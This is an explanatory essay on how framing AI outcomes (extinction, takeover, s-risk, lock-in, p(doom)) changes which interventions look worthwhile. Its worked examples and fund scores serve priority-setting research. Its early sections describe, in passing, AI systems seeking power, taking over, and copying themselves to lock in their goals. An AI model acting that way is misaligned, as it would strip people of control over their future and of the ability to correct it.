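# How the framing of AI outcomes changes which interventions look worthwhile

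## What is an outcome framing, and which AI outcomes are at stake?

An outcome framing is a decision about which outcomes to tell apart and how much each one matters. AI may come to do most of the work, research and decision-making that people do now, and forecasts of how that would end range from lasting prosperity to the death of everyone alive. Funders, researchers and governments who want to improve the odds have limited money and time, so they compare interventions, such as a safety test for new AI models or a treaty on computing power. An intervention is anything they could do to change how probable an outcome is or how good it would be. They need an outcome framing to compare interventions, and two planners who agree on every forecast can rank the same interventions differently if they frame the outcomes differently.

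Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, explains why some researchers take the extreme outcomes seriously. AI systems may outperform people in more and more fields while running inside phones, cars, markets and armies. Some of them may pursue goals, and since money, technology and political influence help with almost any goal, such systems may seek power. Ensuring that their goals include respect for human welfare is an unsolved technical problem. Bales does not think the argument is decisive, and guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. Of the three computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take the danger seriously, while Yann LeCun has ridiculed it.

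### The four choices

An outcome framing is made up of four choices.

1. *Which futures to tell apart.* The coarsest scheme has two boxes, survival and non-survival. A finer one might separate futures that people govern from futures that AI systems govern, and good ones from poor ones within each.
2. *What value each future gets.* Someone may hold that a mediocre future is worth nearly as much as a splendid one, or only a sliver of it. A future with enough misery in it may get a negative value.
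3. *Whose interests count.* The candidates include people alive today, people not yet born, animals, and digital minds if these can feel anything.
4. *Which summary figure to report.* Some people report a probability of survival. Others give their p(doom), a single stated probability that AI leads to extinction or something comparably bad, or the expected value of the future, which is an average over all futures weighted by probability.

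Planners can agree on how likely it is that AI systems will seize control, keep a few million people in comfort and fill the galaxy with copies of themselves, yet still judge that outcome differently. A planner who distinguishes only between survival and extinction would count it as survival. One who cares about what humanity could have become may consider it nearly a total loss. One who counts digital minds would want to know whether the copies are happy, while one who counts only people alive now would ask who the few million are and what happened to everyone else.

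Psychologists use the word "framing" in another sense, to mean different wordings of the same facts. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 students to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. 72 per cent chose the certain option. Another 155 students read the same options as 400 certain deaths against a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths, and 78 per cent of them took the gamble. Because only the wording had changed, Tversky and Kahneman treated the reversal as a failure of rational choice.

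Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, calls such rewordings equivalence frames. Emphasis frames, by contrast, direct attention to different aspects of an issue, such as the moral or the economic cost of homelessness. An outcome framing is more like an emphasis frame, but it also determines what a planner adds up. If a planner starts to count animals and her ranking of interventions changes, she has made no error, because she is now solving a different problem. The distinction between the two kinds of frame is not entirely sharp, since even logically equivalent wordings can carry different information. As Brugman points out, a speaker who mentions the two-thirds in favour of a policy rather than the third against it may be revealing her own opinion. Experiments can show whether such wording changes opinions about AI, but they cannot settle which outcomes deserve weight.

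### Extinction, takeover and other bad ends

Much of the vocabulary for very bad outcomes comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens to cause the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. An existential catastrophe is what happens if the risk comes true. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) sorts these catastrophes into four classes. It uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life and "technological maturity" to mean a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

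- *Extinction*: humanity ends before it reaches technological maturity. For instance, terrorists use an AI model to design a pathogen that kills everyone, and no AI system outlasts its makers.
- *Permanent stagnation*: humanity survives but never reaches maturity. A world government might use AI surveillance to suppress all further research, for good.
- *Flawed realisation*: humanity reaches maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, has a case that fits: a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals takes over, creates a future of almost no value and conserves humans much as humans conserve giant pandas.
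- *Subsequent ruination*: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then ruins them. A flourishing civilisation could entrust its defence to AI systems that later fight a war it never recovers from.

Philosophers still disagree about how to define existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the options, including whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential risk and existential hope*, chose expected value, which let them define an opposite concept, existential hope, as the chance of something extremely good happening. A coup might make a good future very improbable without ruling it out. If "potential" means the best future still possible, the coup has destroyed none of it, but it has greatly reduced expected value. Greaves also asks whether to judge a catastrophe by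 the prospects at the time or by how things turn out. An AI takeover that looked ruinous but went well by luck would be a catastrophe by the first standard but not by the second.

Several narrower terms overlap with Bostrom's. *Human extinction* is the death of all humans and their descendants, including any whose minds run on computers. *Total extinction* is the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, including AI. An AI that killed everyone and then built its own civilisation would cause human extinction but not total extinction.

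*AI takeover* means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not humans die. Bales uses the term only when AI systems actively seize power, and he distinguishes three kinds of loss that could follow. AI systems might hold illegitimate power over people (domination), people might lose the capacity to build decent lives (incapacitation), or humanity might lose its influence over the course of civilisation (disenfranchisement). *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process with no abrupt seizure of power, in which AI replaces human labour and thought step by step and humans lose influence over the economy, culture and states.

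An *s-risk* is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) adds that the amount must be large relative to the suffering otherwise expected in the future. A future can contain such suffering and still be good overall. In the essay's example, adding 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones is an s-risk but not an existential risk.

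A *trajectory change* is a lasting change in how good the future is that doesn't come from preventing existential catastrophe. *Lock-in* is the point after which values, institutions or the distribution of power are effectively permanent. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* explains that AI could cause lock-in because an AI system that judges plans by its present goals has reason to make sure its successors keep those goals. Digital agents can also copy themselves exactly and store backups, which makes it easier to enforce a constitution indefinitely. *Beyond Existential Risk* rates lock-in this century as at least as likely as extinction, but gives no calculation to support this judgement.

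The table applies the terms to five cases.

| Case | Human extinction | Total extinction | AI takeover | Existential catastrophe | S-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-designed pathogen kills everyone and no AI remains | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AI kills everyone and builds its own civilisation | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on how good that civilisation is | Depends on whether it contains vast suffering |
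| AI rules a near-worthless future and conserves humans | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A human world government locks in slightly worse institutions | No | No | No | No, but a trajectory change | No |
| 10²⁵ unhappy beings live among 10³⁵ happy ones | No | No | No | No | Yes |

### Expected value and the size of a change

To compare interventions that act on such different outcomes, planners often use expected value. They list the possible futures, give each a probability *p* and a value *v*, multiply, and add up the results:

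EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose there are three possible futures: extinction, worth 0, with a probability of 10 per cent; a mediocre future, worth 40, at 60 per cent; and an excellent one, worth 100, at 30 per cent. The expected value is 0 + 24 + 30 = 54. An intervention that moves two percentage points of probability from extinction to the mediocre future raises the expected value by 0.02 × 40 = 0.8, and this change is the measure of the intervention. *Beyond Existential Risk* measures the change against a baseline in which the planner wastes the time or money.

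The measure does not directly include the size of the problem. Suppose two equally bad dangers have probabilities of 20 per cent and 2 per cent. If a million dollars would lower the probability of the more likely danger by 0.01 percentage points, or that of the less likely one by 0.05, the money would do five times as much good spent on the less likely one.

A percentage-point change is the difference between two probabilities, whereas a proportional change is a fraction of the starting probability. Tversky and Kahneman discuss a hypothetical vaccine that cuts the chance of catching a disease from 20 to 10 per cent, which is a fall of ten percentage points, or one half. A cut from 2 to 1 per cent is also a fall of one half, but it is only one percentage point and prevents a tenth as many cases. Expected value depends on the change in percentage points, so the value of a programme that "cuts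 AI risk by 10 per cent" depends on the starting risk. The cut is five percentage points for someone who puts the risk at 50 per cent, but a tenth of a point for someone who puts it at 1 per cent. Their estimates of the programme's value can therefore differ fiftyfold even if they agree that it cuts the risk by a tenth.

### Different values, or lost information

People who use the same framing can disagree because they have different forecasts. When people have the same forecasts but reach different conclusions because of their framings, either the framings express different values or one leaves out information that the other keeps. Showing both people the full list of futures, with agreed probabilities, reveals which explanation is right. If they still rank the interventions differently, they differ in values. If one of them changes her ranking after seeing the list, her framing had left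 out something she cares about.

People's values differ in how much weight they give to suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk uses the term "normative exchange rate" for the amount of happiness needed to make up for a given amount of suffering. Suppose the future holds, in expectation, 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering. Someone with an exchange rate of one to one values this future at +95. Someone who requires 30 units of happiness per unit of suffering values it at 100 − 150 = −50, so for them a higher chance of survival is bad, other things equal. More detail about the future would not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on what it contains.

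An outcome framing can leave out information that matters to a decision. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical case in which terrorists will be able to kill everyone with advanced bioweapons, and a strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. The same government would lock in more authoritarian rule and less cultural diversity, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at all times. Anyone who looks only at the probability of survival would approve of the government, because that probability rises from 99 to 100 per cent, and would miss the 5 per cent loss. Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that one should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, leads to the same choice.

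The full sum comes out the other way. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if it is avoided, on a scale where catastrophe is worth 0. With *b* for the baseline and *x* for the action, the change in expected value is

ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The essay calls the part before the plus sign the action's existential impact and the part after it the trajectory impact. If the future without the world government is worth 100, the existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = +1 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, so the world government makes things worse by 4. A planner who values freedom and diversity but reports only *P* will recommend the world government, against her own values.

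The formula also shows that a coarse framing does no harm when none of the available actions changes *K*. The trajectory impact is then always zero, and the probability of survival alone ranks the actions correctly. This happens when all the futures in the "survival" box are about equally good, or when nobody can shift the odds among them. Bostrom set a similar condition on his concept, saying it is most useful if likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously.

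Whether a category of outcomes is too broad depends on the planner's values. Center on Long-Term Risk objects that Bostrom's definition of existential risk "lumps together" extinction and futures full of suffering. A planner who thinks an empty universe and a miserable one equally bad loses nothing by grouping them, but one who thinks misery far worse loses the distinction that matters most to her. Narrower categories each need their own probability and value, which may be little better than guesses for events that have never happened, so keeping every distinction can complicate the calculation without making it more informative.

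## How can different framings rank the same interventions differently?

Suppose the arrival of advanced AI could lead to one of five outcomes, and a planner can pay for one of four interventions, which all cost the same. The numbers in this invented example are not forecasts.

| Outcome | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 10% | 0 |
| AI takeover with humans alive | 10% | 0 |
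| Mediocre survival | 65% | 10 |
| Flourishing | 14% | 100 |
| Vast suffering | 1% | −100 |

Humans die out only under extinction. Mediocre survival leaves people in charge of a future worth a tenth of a flourishing one, and vast suffering is as bad as flourishing is good. The interventions shift probability between these outcomes:

- *Protection against mass death*, such as shelters and vaccine stockpiles, moves 2 percentage points from extinction to mediocre survival.
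- *Alignment research*, which tries to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, moves 1 point from extinction and 1.5 points from takeover to mediocre survival.
- *Work on institutions*, such as legal limits on who may control the most powerful systems, moves 1 point from mediocre survival to flourishing.
- *Work against the worst conflicts* moves 0.3 points from vast suffering to takeover. AI systems still rule, but without creating misery on that scale.

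Four planners accept all these probabilities and shifts. The first wants to save the species and looks only at the risk of extinction. The second wants to lower p(doom) and counts extinction, takeover and vast suffering as doom, for a combined probability of 21 per cent. The third calculates expected value from the table. The fourth does the same but values vast suffering at −1,000, ten times worse than in the table.

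| What the planner measures | Protection | Alignment | Institutions | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in extinction risk (points) | **2** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in p(doom) (points) | 2 | **2.5** | 0 | 0 |
| Gain in expected value | 0.20 | 0.25 | **0.90** | 0.30 |
| The same, with vast suffering at −1,000 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.90 | **3.00** |

Each intervention ranks first under one framing. The institutional work gains 0.01 × (100 − 10) = 0.90, but it doesn't lower p(doom), because mediocre survival and flourishing both count as "not doom". The work against conflicts doesn't lower p(doom) either, since it only replaces one kind of doom with another.

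The planners who calculate expected value differ only in how bad they think suffering is. Whether the other two have made a mistake depends on what they care about. Someone who values only the survival of the species should fund protection. But if the planner who reports p(doom) would assign the outcomes the values in the table, she loses 0.65 of expected value by choosing alignment over institutions.

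### When the simpler figure picks the right winner

The institutional work ranks high because mediocre survival is worth so little. If mediocre survival were worth 95, the gains in expected value would be 1.9 for protection, 2.375 for alignment, 0.05 for institutions and 0.3 for conflicts. Alignment would rank first, and a planner who looked only at p(doom) would have chosen correctly. Apart from the small chance of vast suffering, every future would then be close to worthless or close to the best, which fits the claim known as Dichotomy.

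Mediocre survival does not have to be worth nearly that much for alignment to come out ahead. If it is worth *m*, alignment gains 0.025*m* and institutions gain 0.01 × (100 − *m*), so alignment wins when *m* is above about 29. Ranking by p(doom) therefore gives the right answer here even for someone who thinks mediocre survival is only a third as good as flourishing. If the institutional work moves 2 points instead of 1, the threshold rises to about 44.

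Participants in the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) debated the similar question of whether extra effort does more good by making extinction less likely or by making the futures in which people survive more valuable. In the example, two planners could give opposite answers because one puts *m* at 20 and the other at 40.

The ranking also depends on how much a takeover is worth. If a takeover is worth nothing, alignment has a higher expected value than protection because it moves more probability out of worthless outcomes. Protection has the higher expected value once a takeover that leaves humans alive is worth more than a third as much as mediocre survival.

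If mediocre survival is again valued at 10, the work against conflicts ranks above the institutional work when vast suffering is worse than −300, since 0.003 × 300 = 0.90. A planner therefore only has to decide whether vast suffering is worse than −300, without settling on an exact value.

### Which inputs are facts and which are values

The probabilities, the costs and the size of each shift are factual inputs. Nobody knows them well, but forecasts of them can be right or wrong. How bad suffering is compared with how good flourishing is, and whether anything besides the survival of the species matters, are questions of value.

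A factual error can change the ranking, as can a change in values. The work against conflicts ranks first if vast suffering is more than three times as bad as the table assumes. It also ranks first if suffering stays at −100 but the institutional work produces a shift of less than a third of a point, rather than a full point. Planners who disagree about the ranking should find out whether they disagree about how bad suffering is or about the size of the shift, because evidence could help them estimate the shift.

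The example states each shift in percentage points, so the starting probabilities do not affect the gains. They only limit how large a shift can be. The probability of vast suffering starts at 1%, so no intervention can lower it by more than 1 point.

Some inputs mix predictions with value judgements. For example, a score of 10 for mediocre survival combines a forecast of what life would be like with a judgement of how much that matters. Two people who value political freedom equally may score that future differently because only one of them expects its inhabitants to be politically free.

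### Tools for comparing real projects

Rethink Priorities, a research charity, has built a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model (2023) that does this kind of arithmetic for donors. It compares work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users enter a range of possible values for each uncertain quantity. The model then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value from each range, calculates the result and repeats this 150,000 times. It reports the benefit per $1,000 in a common unit based on the disability-adjusted life year, which is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. In some runs a project achieves nothing, and in others it causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened.

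With inputs that Rethink Priorities found plausible, work against existential risk had the highest expected value in the long term. Most of that value came from rare runs with extreme inputs. It depended mainly on how long civilisation lasts and how fast it spreads through space, and little on the value of each life. Because of the rare runs, the average over 150,000 runs varied between positive and negative, and it stabilised only after billions of runs.

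The model also has a built-in outcome framing. It measures work on existential risk by the years of human life that work adds, and covers only projects that lower the near-term risk of extinction. Rethink Priorities lists better institutional decision-making among the projects the model cannot represent, so a planner could not use the model to evaluate the institutional work in the invented example.

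A newer tool, the Donor Compass (2026), separates facts from values more clearly. It starts from estimates of what each of several charitable funds achieves in six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away. The user then supplies a "worldview", made up of a moral weight for each kind of effect, a discount factor for each period and an attitude to risk. For each effect, the score is

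score = moral weight × Σₜ (valueₜ × discount factorₜ)

and a fund's total is the sum over its effects.

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives results for a donor with $10 million who cares about humans in every period, gives animals no weight, and counts effects more than 500 years away at a tenth of their size. If she is risk-neutral, meaning she goes by expected value alone, all the money goes to Sentinel Bio, a fund for protection against pandemics and other biological threats. If she distrusts the most optimistic estimates, all of it goes to GiveWell, which funds global health and development. Her moral weights, discounts and the data are the same in both cases.

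| Fund | Score if risk-neutral | Score if sceptical of the upside |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear weapons fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI safety fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The funds that work against extinction get their huge scores from future generations. In the data, these funds add around 10³² years of human life more than 500 years from now, and even a tenth of that exceeds anything GiveWell can do for people alive now.

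The sceptical setting gives full weight to simulated results up to the 97.5th percentile, ordered from worst to best. Above that, the weight falls steeply, to 1 per cent at the 99th percentile and zero by the 99.9th. GiveWell's score hardly changes, because its best results are not far from its typical ones. The other three scores turn negative.

A fund can score negatively even if it is unlikely to do harm, because the setting counts a small chance of a very bad result in full but discounts most of a small chance of a very good one. The AI fund's sceptical score is negative and more than twenty times as large as its positive risk-neutral score, so the risk-neutral score is what remains after enormous possible gains and harms nearly cancel out. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* calls the 97.5 per cent threshold a judgement call and acknowledges that a different threshold would have produced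 different results.

### Combining several framings

A donor may be unsure which attitude to risk is right. If she gives the sceptical view a probability of 80 per cent and the risk-neutral view 20 per cent, she could split her budget in those proportions, with $8 million for GiveWell and $2 million for Sentinel Bio. She could also average each fund's scores across the two views and pay for the winner, a method called maximising expected choiceworthiness. Sentinel Bio's average is then

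0.2 × (1.12 × 10³¹) + 0.8 × (−5.18 × 10²⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10³⁰

GiveWell's average is about 20,000, so Sentinel Bio gets the full $10 million, even though the donor thinks the view that favours it is probably wrong. On the published scores, a probability of about 4.5 per cent for the risk-neutral view would be enough for Sentinel Bio to get the money. Averaging therefore gives most of the influence to the framing that produces the largest numbers.

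The same problem arises with a wider range of moral views. In the moral parliament tool from the charity Rethink Priorities, users assign delegates to moral theories in proportion to how plausible they find each theory. They also choose a rule for combining the delegates' verdicts on hypothetical projects. Rethink Priorities modelled one parliament on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. It then compared nine projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

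No single way of dividing the money was clearly best. Following only the most popular theory favoured preventing catastrophes, while averaging the scores split the money between shrimp welfare and AI. Ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare alone. Giving each theory its own share of the budget spread the money most widely.

Changing an assumption also had different effects under different rules. Rethink Priorities tested what happened when it assumed ten times larger benefits for a project to raise public awareness of existential threats. With every theory equally represented, the project went from doing poorly to winning under averaging, but not under approval voting, which favors projects that are acceptable under many theories. The increase made no difference under the theory that counts only people alive today.

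Rethink Priorities now uses the model behind the Donor Compass to run a fund, which gave out more than $700,000 in its first round, according to its *Cross-Cause Fund*. At its launch in May 2026, the fund combined 14 worldviews. Five of them, with 30 per cent of the total weight, ignore everything more than 100 years away. Without such worldviews, the far future would dominate. Rethink Priorities staff explained to a commenter that any weight meaningfully above zero on the period beyond 500 years gives the catastrophe funds very large scores.

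Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* states that the moral weight of animals, attitudes to risk and doubts about whether anyone can foresee the far future matter at least as much as cost-effectiveness. A check on one factual input is consistent with this. The launch model cut the estimated effectiveness of all funds outside AI safety by 40 per cent to allow for the chance that AI makes their work useless. A staff member chose the 40 per cent figure after informally asking several people. Rethink Priorities reported that raising the cut to 90 per cent would send little extra money to AI safety, partly because long shots remain unattractive under the cautious worldviews.

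Other factual inputs matter more. According to Rethink Priorities, small changes in how total extinction risk is divided among AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons can shift a significant part of the budget. The launch version also scored the catastrophe funds only by expected years of life saved, so a grant that improved futures in which humanity survives, without making survival more likely, would have received no credit under any of the 14 worldviews.

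## What does a single probability of doom tell a decision-maker?

In the invented example, the planner got a p(doom) of 21 per cent by adding up three rows of a table that anyone could inspect. People who quote a p(doom) in interviews or online seldom publish such a table, so anyone who wants to act on their figures first has to find out what event they meant, when it would happen and what they assumed about everything else.

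### What the figure leaves out

The word "doom" can refer to several different events. In a comment on *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay by Isaac King, a reader imagined a conversation between Alice and Bob. Both think that humanity will very probably lose power to AI, and neither is especially worried that AI will kill everyone. Alice gives a p(doom) of 90 per cent because she counts the loss of power as doom. Bob counts only extinction, so he says 5 per cent and adds that AI is worth the risk. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob expects humans to stay in charge. They never discuss their real disagreement, which is whether advanced AI is worth the loss of power.

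Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, avoided this problem in 2023 by publishing a separate estimate for each event. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Event | Estimate | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from AI systems that humans build, 7% from later systems that AI builds |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% in a takeover, 9% from other causes such as war |
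| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths from other causes, 15% other failures such as a permanent dystopia |

Any of the three could be quoted as Christiano's p(doom), although the largest is more than double the smallest. The events also overlap, so adding the rows would count some futures twice. He warned that his estimates were so rough that one could be 33 per cent one day and 66 per cent another.

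He made the list because people had misread figures he gave on the podcast *Bankless*. Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, quotes him as putting the chance of a takeover with many or most humans dead at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent. The headline gave only the top of that range and called the event an "apocalypse".

Two figures can also differ because they have different deadlines, or because only one assumes that someone builds advanced AI. Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2021 that the chance of an AI catastrophe was about 5 per cent, while the Future Fund, a grantmaker, later put it at 15 per cent. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, points out that they were answering different questions. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070 and allows for the possibility that nobody builds advanced AI by then. The Future Fund's estimate assumes that advanced AI is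 built and has no cut-off. Someone who sees a 50 per cent chance of advanced AI by 2070, and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if it comes, could truthfully put the risk at either 5 or 10 per cent.

A probability of doom may or may not allow for people's efforts to prevent it. Christiano's estimate of a 15 per cent chance of takeover by human-built AI does allow for them. He thought the chance would be about 50 per cent if nobody made any effort, though he admitted that "no effort" is hard to define. A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) explains why the difference matters. If astronomers saw a large asteroid heading for Earth, governments would probably try to deflect it and might succeed. Someone who counts on this will give a low probability of extinction by asteroid, but cancelling the deflection programme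 because the probability is low would be a mistake. Forecasters can estimate the natural risk from an asteroid by leaving out human action, but they have no clear baseline for AI, since companies have commercial reasons to make their systems controllable even if they never think about extinction.

Finally, a speaker may report either the probability her own reasoning implies or one she has adjusted for other people's opinions. She might reach 40 per cent from her own arguments but settle on 15 because most informed people say 5. A government that averages many adjusted figures has less independent evidence than it seems to, because each speaker has already taken the others' views into account.

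### Why the level does not set the priority

Even with all these details, a funder would not know what to pay for, because the size of a risk does not show how much an action would reduce it. A p(doom) of 99 per cent might mean that funders should spend every available dollar on the problem, or that no amount of money would help.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who considers human survival very unlikely, proposed a measure of progress for people who share his outlook. In his 2022 essay "Death with Dignity", he urged them to raise humanity's log-odds of survival. If *s* is the probability of survival, the odds are *s* divided by 1 − *s*, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

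log-odds = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*))

Adding 0.5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.65. The effect on the probability of survival depends on where it starts.

| p(doom) before | Odds of survival before | Odds after | Probability of survival after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 31.3 | 96.9% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.65 | 62.2% | 12.2 |
| 99% | 0.0101 | 0.0167 | 1.64% | 0.64 |

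The same improvement in log-odds is worth about six times as much at a p(doom) of 50 per cent as at 5 per cent, and 19 times as much as at 99 per cent. For small improvements, the gain in probability is roughly *s* × (1 − *s*) times the change in log-odds, where *s* is the probability of survival. This gain is greatest when survival is as likely as not. On this calculation, someone with a p(doom) of 50 per cent has more reason to fund the work than someone with a p(doom) of 99 per cent.

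The calculation assumes that a project multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the starting probability, which may be false. If p(doom) is 99 per cent because AI could kill everyone in many separate ways, a project that blocks one of them may hardly change the odds. Someone who thinks there is only one way could expect the same project to remove nearly all the risk.

Log-odds can also mislead a planner who doesn't know how bad her position is. Say she thinks p(doom) is equally likely to be 50 or 99 per cent. One project would add 0.5 to the log-odds of survival only if the true figure is 50 per cent, and another would add 0.5 only if it is 99 per cent. Each adds 0.25 to the log-odds on average, so they look equally good by that measure, but the first raises her overall probability of survival by 6.1 percentage points and the second by only 0.3.

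The measure is better suited to describing how much someone has changed their mind. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, argues that a rise in p(doom) from 3 to 8 per cent is huge. The odds nearly triple, which takes fairly strong evidence. But a funder who could eliminate the risk would reduce the probability of doom by only five percentage points more than before.

### One average, different worlds

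A p(doom) of 20 per cent could mean that the risk is 20 per cent regardless of facts the speaker doesn't know, such as how hard alignment is. It could also mean that doom is nearly certain in a fifth of the worlds the speaker finds plausible and very unlikely in the others.

Suppose the risk of doom is 99 per cent in a fifth of possible worlds and 0.25 per cent in the rest, which averages 20 per cent. Work that adds 0.5 to the log-odds of survival in every world would then raise the average chance of survival by only 0.2 percentage points. If the risk were 20 per cent in every world, the same work would raise it by 6.8 points.

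Research into which world is real has the opposite pattern. Suppose survival is worth 100, doom is worth 0, and a permanent halt to AI development would guarantee survival but leave a future worth only 90. In both cases the expected value is 80 without a halt and 90 with one. If a test could show which world is real, a planner in the divided case would order a halt only in the dangerous world, which has a one-in-five chance of being real, and the expected value would rise to 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 99.75 = 97.8. The test is therefore worth 7.8 in the divided case and nothing in the uniform case, where there is no uncertainty about which world is real.

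Bates argues that reality is closer to the divided case. He asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each of six steps towards a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, assuming that someone invents the technology. One step was that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones. Another was that an AI system that gained some power would go on to disempower nearly everyone. Multiplying the typical answers gave a risk of 18.7 per cent.

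Bates then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers together and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3 per cent, and about one in 20 was 50 per cent or higher. Low results are common because a single low answer makes the product small. For example, if four answers are 60 per cent and one is 10 per cent, the product is at most 1.3 per cent, whatever the sixth answer is.

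Bates recommends that funders prepare one strategy for a high-risk world and another for a low-risk world. In a high-risk world, it might make sense to give up much of AI's economic benefit. In a low-risk world, governments could treat AI much as they treat natural pandemics, doing little to prevent them but responding on an enormous scale if one breaks out. He would also spend far more on learning which kind of world this is, especially on whether people could contain an AI system that tried to seize power.

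Bates's headline figure for the risk, 1.6 per cent, drew objections. It is a geometric mean of odds, calculated by averaging the log-odds and converting the result back into a probability. If half of the plausible worlds have a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe and the other half have a 49 per cent risk, the overall probability is 25 per cent, but this method gives only about 9 per cent. The ordinary mean of Bates's simulated risks is about 9.7 per cent, six times his headline figure. Bates replied that the geometric mean is a reasonable way to pool forecasts, and that the spread matters more than any average.

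The random draws also mixed different people's answers. Someone who is optimistic about one step is often optimistic about the rest, and when Bates kept each person's answers together, the ordinary mean rose to about 17 per cent. Critics also objected to the chain of six steps. Six random numbers between 10 and 90 per cent have an average product of about 1.6 per cent, whatever they are supposed to describe. A model with several separate routes to catastrophe would tend to produce higher figures. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, also questions "linear" models of AI risk, and argues that someone with no view either way about their separate layers should arrive at a higher p(doom) than it first seems, because of how the layers relate to one another.

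The most damaging objection for a planner is that the spread Bates measured shows how much people disagree, not how much the risk varies between plausible worlds. One respondent might think that survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. Another might think the risk is either 1 or 99 per cent, with equal probability. Both would answer 50 per cent, so the survey cannot distinguish their views. Bates's advice to look for variation between worlds is sound, but his results do not show that there is an even chance of living in a low-risk one.

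A planner also can't assume that the level of risk in her world is fixed. If AI is dangerous mainly when careless companies can build it, laws that stop those companies from building it could turn a high-risk world into a low-risk one. Near-certain doom in a fifth of possible worlds would then be a reason to work on such laws.

### Should people stop quoting it?

King thinks p(doom) is bad rhetoric as well as ambiguous, but describes the essay as speculation informed by arguments on Twitter. Most people find explicit probabilities strange, and if they first see one attached to a strange claim about AI, they may reject both. Campaigners persuaded the public to worry about climate change and nuclear war without centring the debate on probabilities. King would tell a general audience, "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology." One reader objected that people could reply that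 all technologies are risky and humans are still here, which is hard to rebut without probabilities. King also thinks people now choose a p(doom) partly to show which side they are on.

Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom) too, although some people assumed from his essay on log-odds that he had popularised it. In a thread in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he compares the figure's social role to that of an astrological sign. He wants to know the risk given a particular action, and he notes that people with the same number may have wildly different ideas about how AI works. He adds that most people lack the training to give meaningful probabilities, and that forcing an intuition into a number may distort it. He would rather ask what "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" would prevent extinction.

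Asking people what policy would prevent doom would certainly be more informative than asking for a number. One person might call for a worldwide halt enforced by treaty, and another might say that no new policy is needed. But readers found the question unclear. It doesn't specify whether the policy is one for the United Nations, American regulators or the heads of AI companies. It also treats prevention as all or nothing, although any policy leaves some risk, and respondents might have 10 per cent in mind or 1 per cent. A person's answer also depends on beliefs about AI that the answer doesn't reveal. One reader preferred to estimate the probability of a specific bad outcome given stated facts about AI and stated precautions. That would keep the number but tie it to an action, as Yudkowsky demands.

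Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, object only to the use of such figures in public policy. They argue that a government must be able to justify restricting what people may do, and that nobody can justify these numbers. Nothing like extinction by AI has happened before, so there are no past cases to use as a guide. Scientists can calculate the risk from asteroids using physics and records of smaller impacts, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median among "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting other events, was 0.38 per cent.

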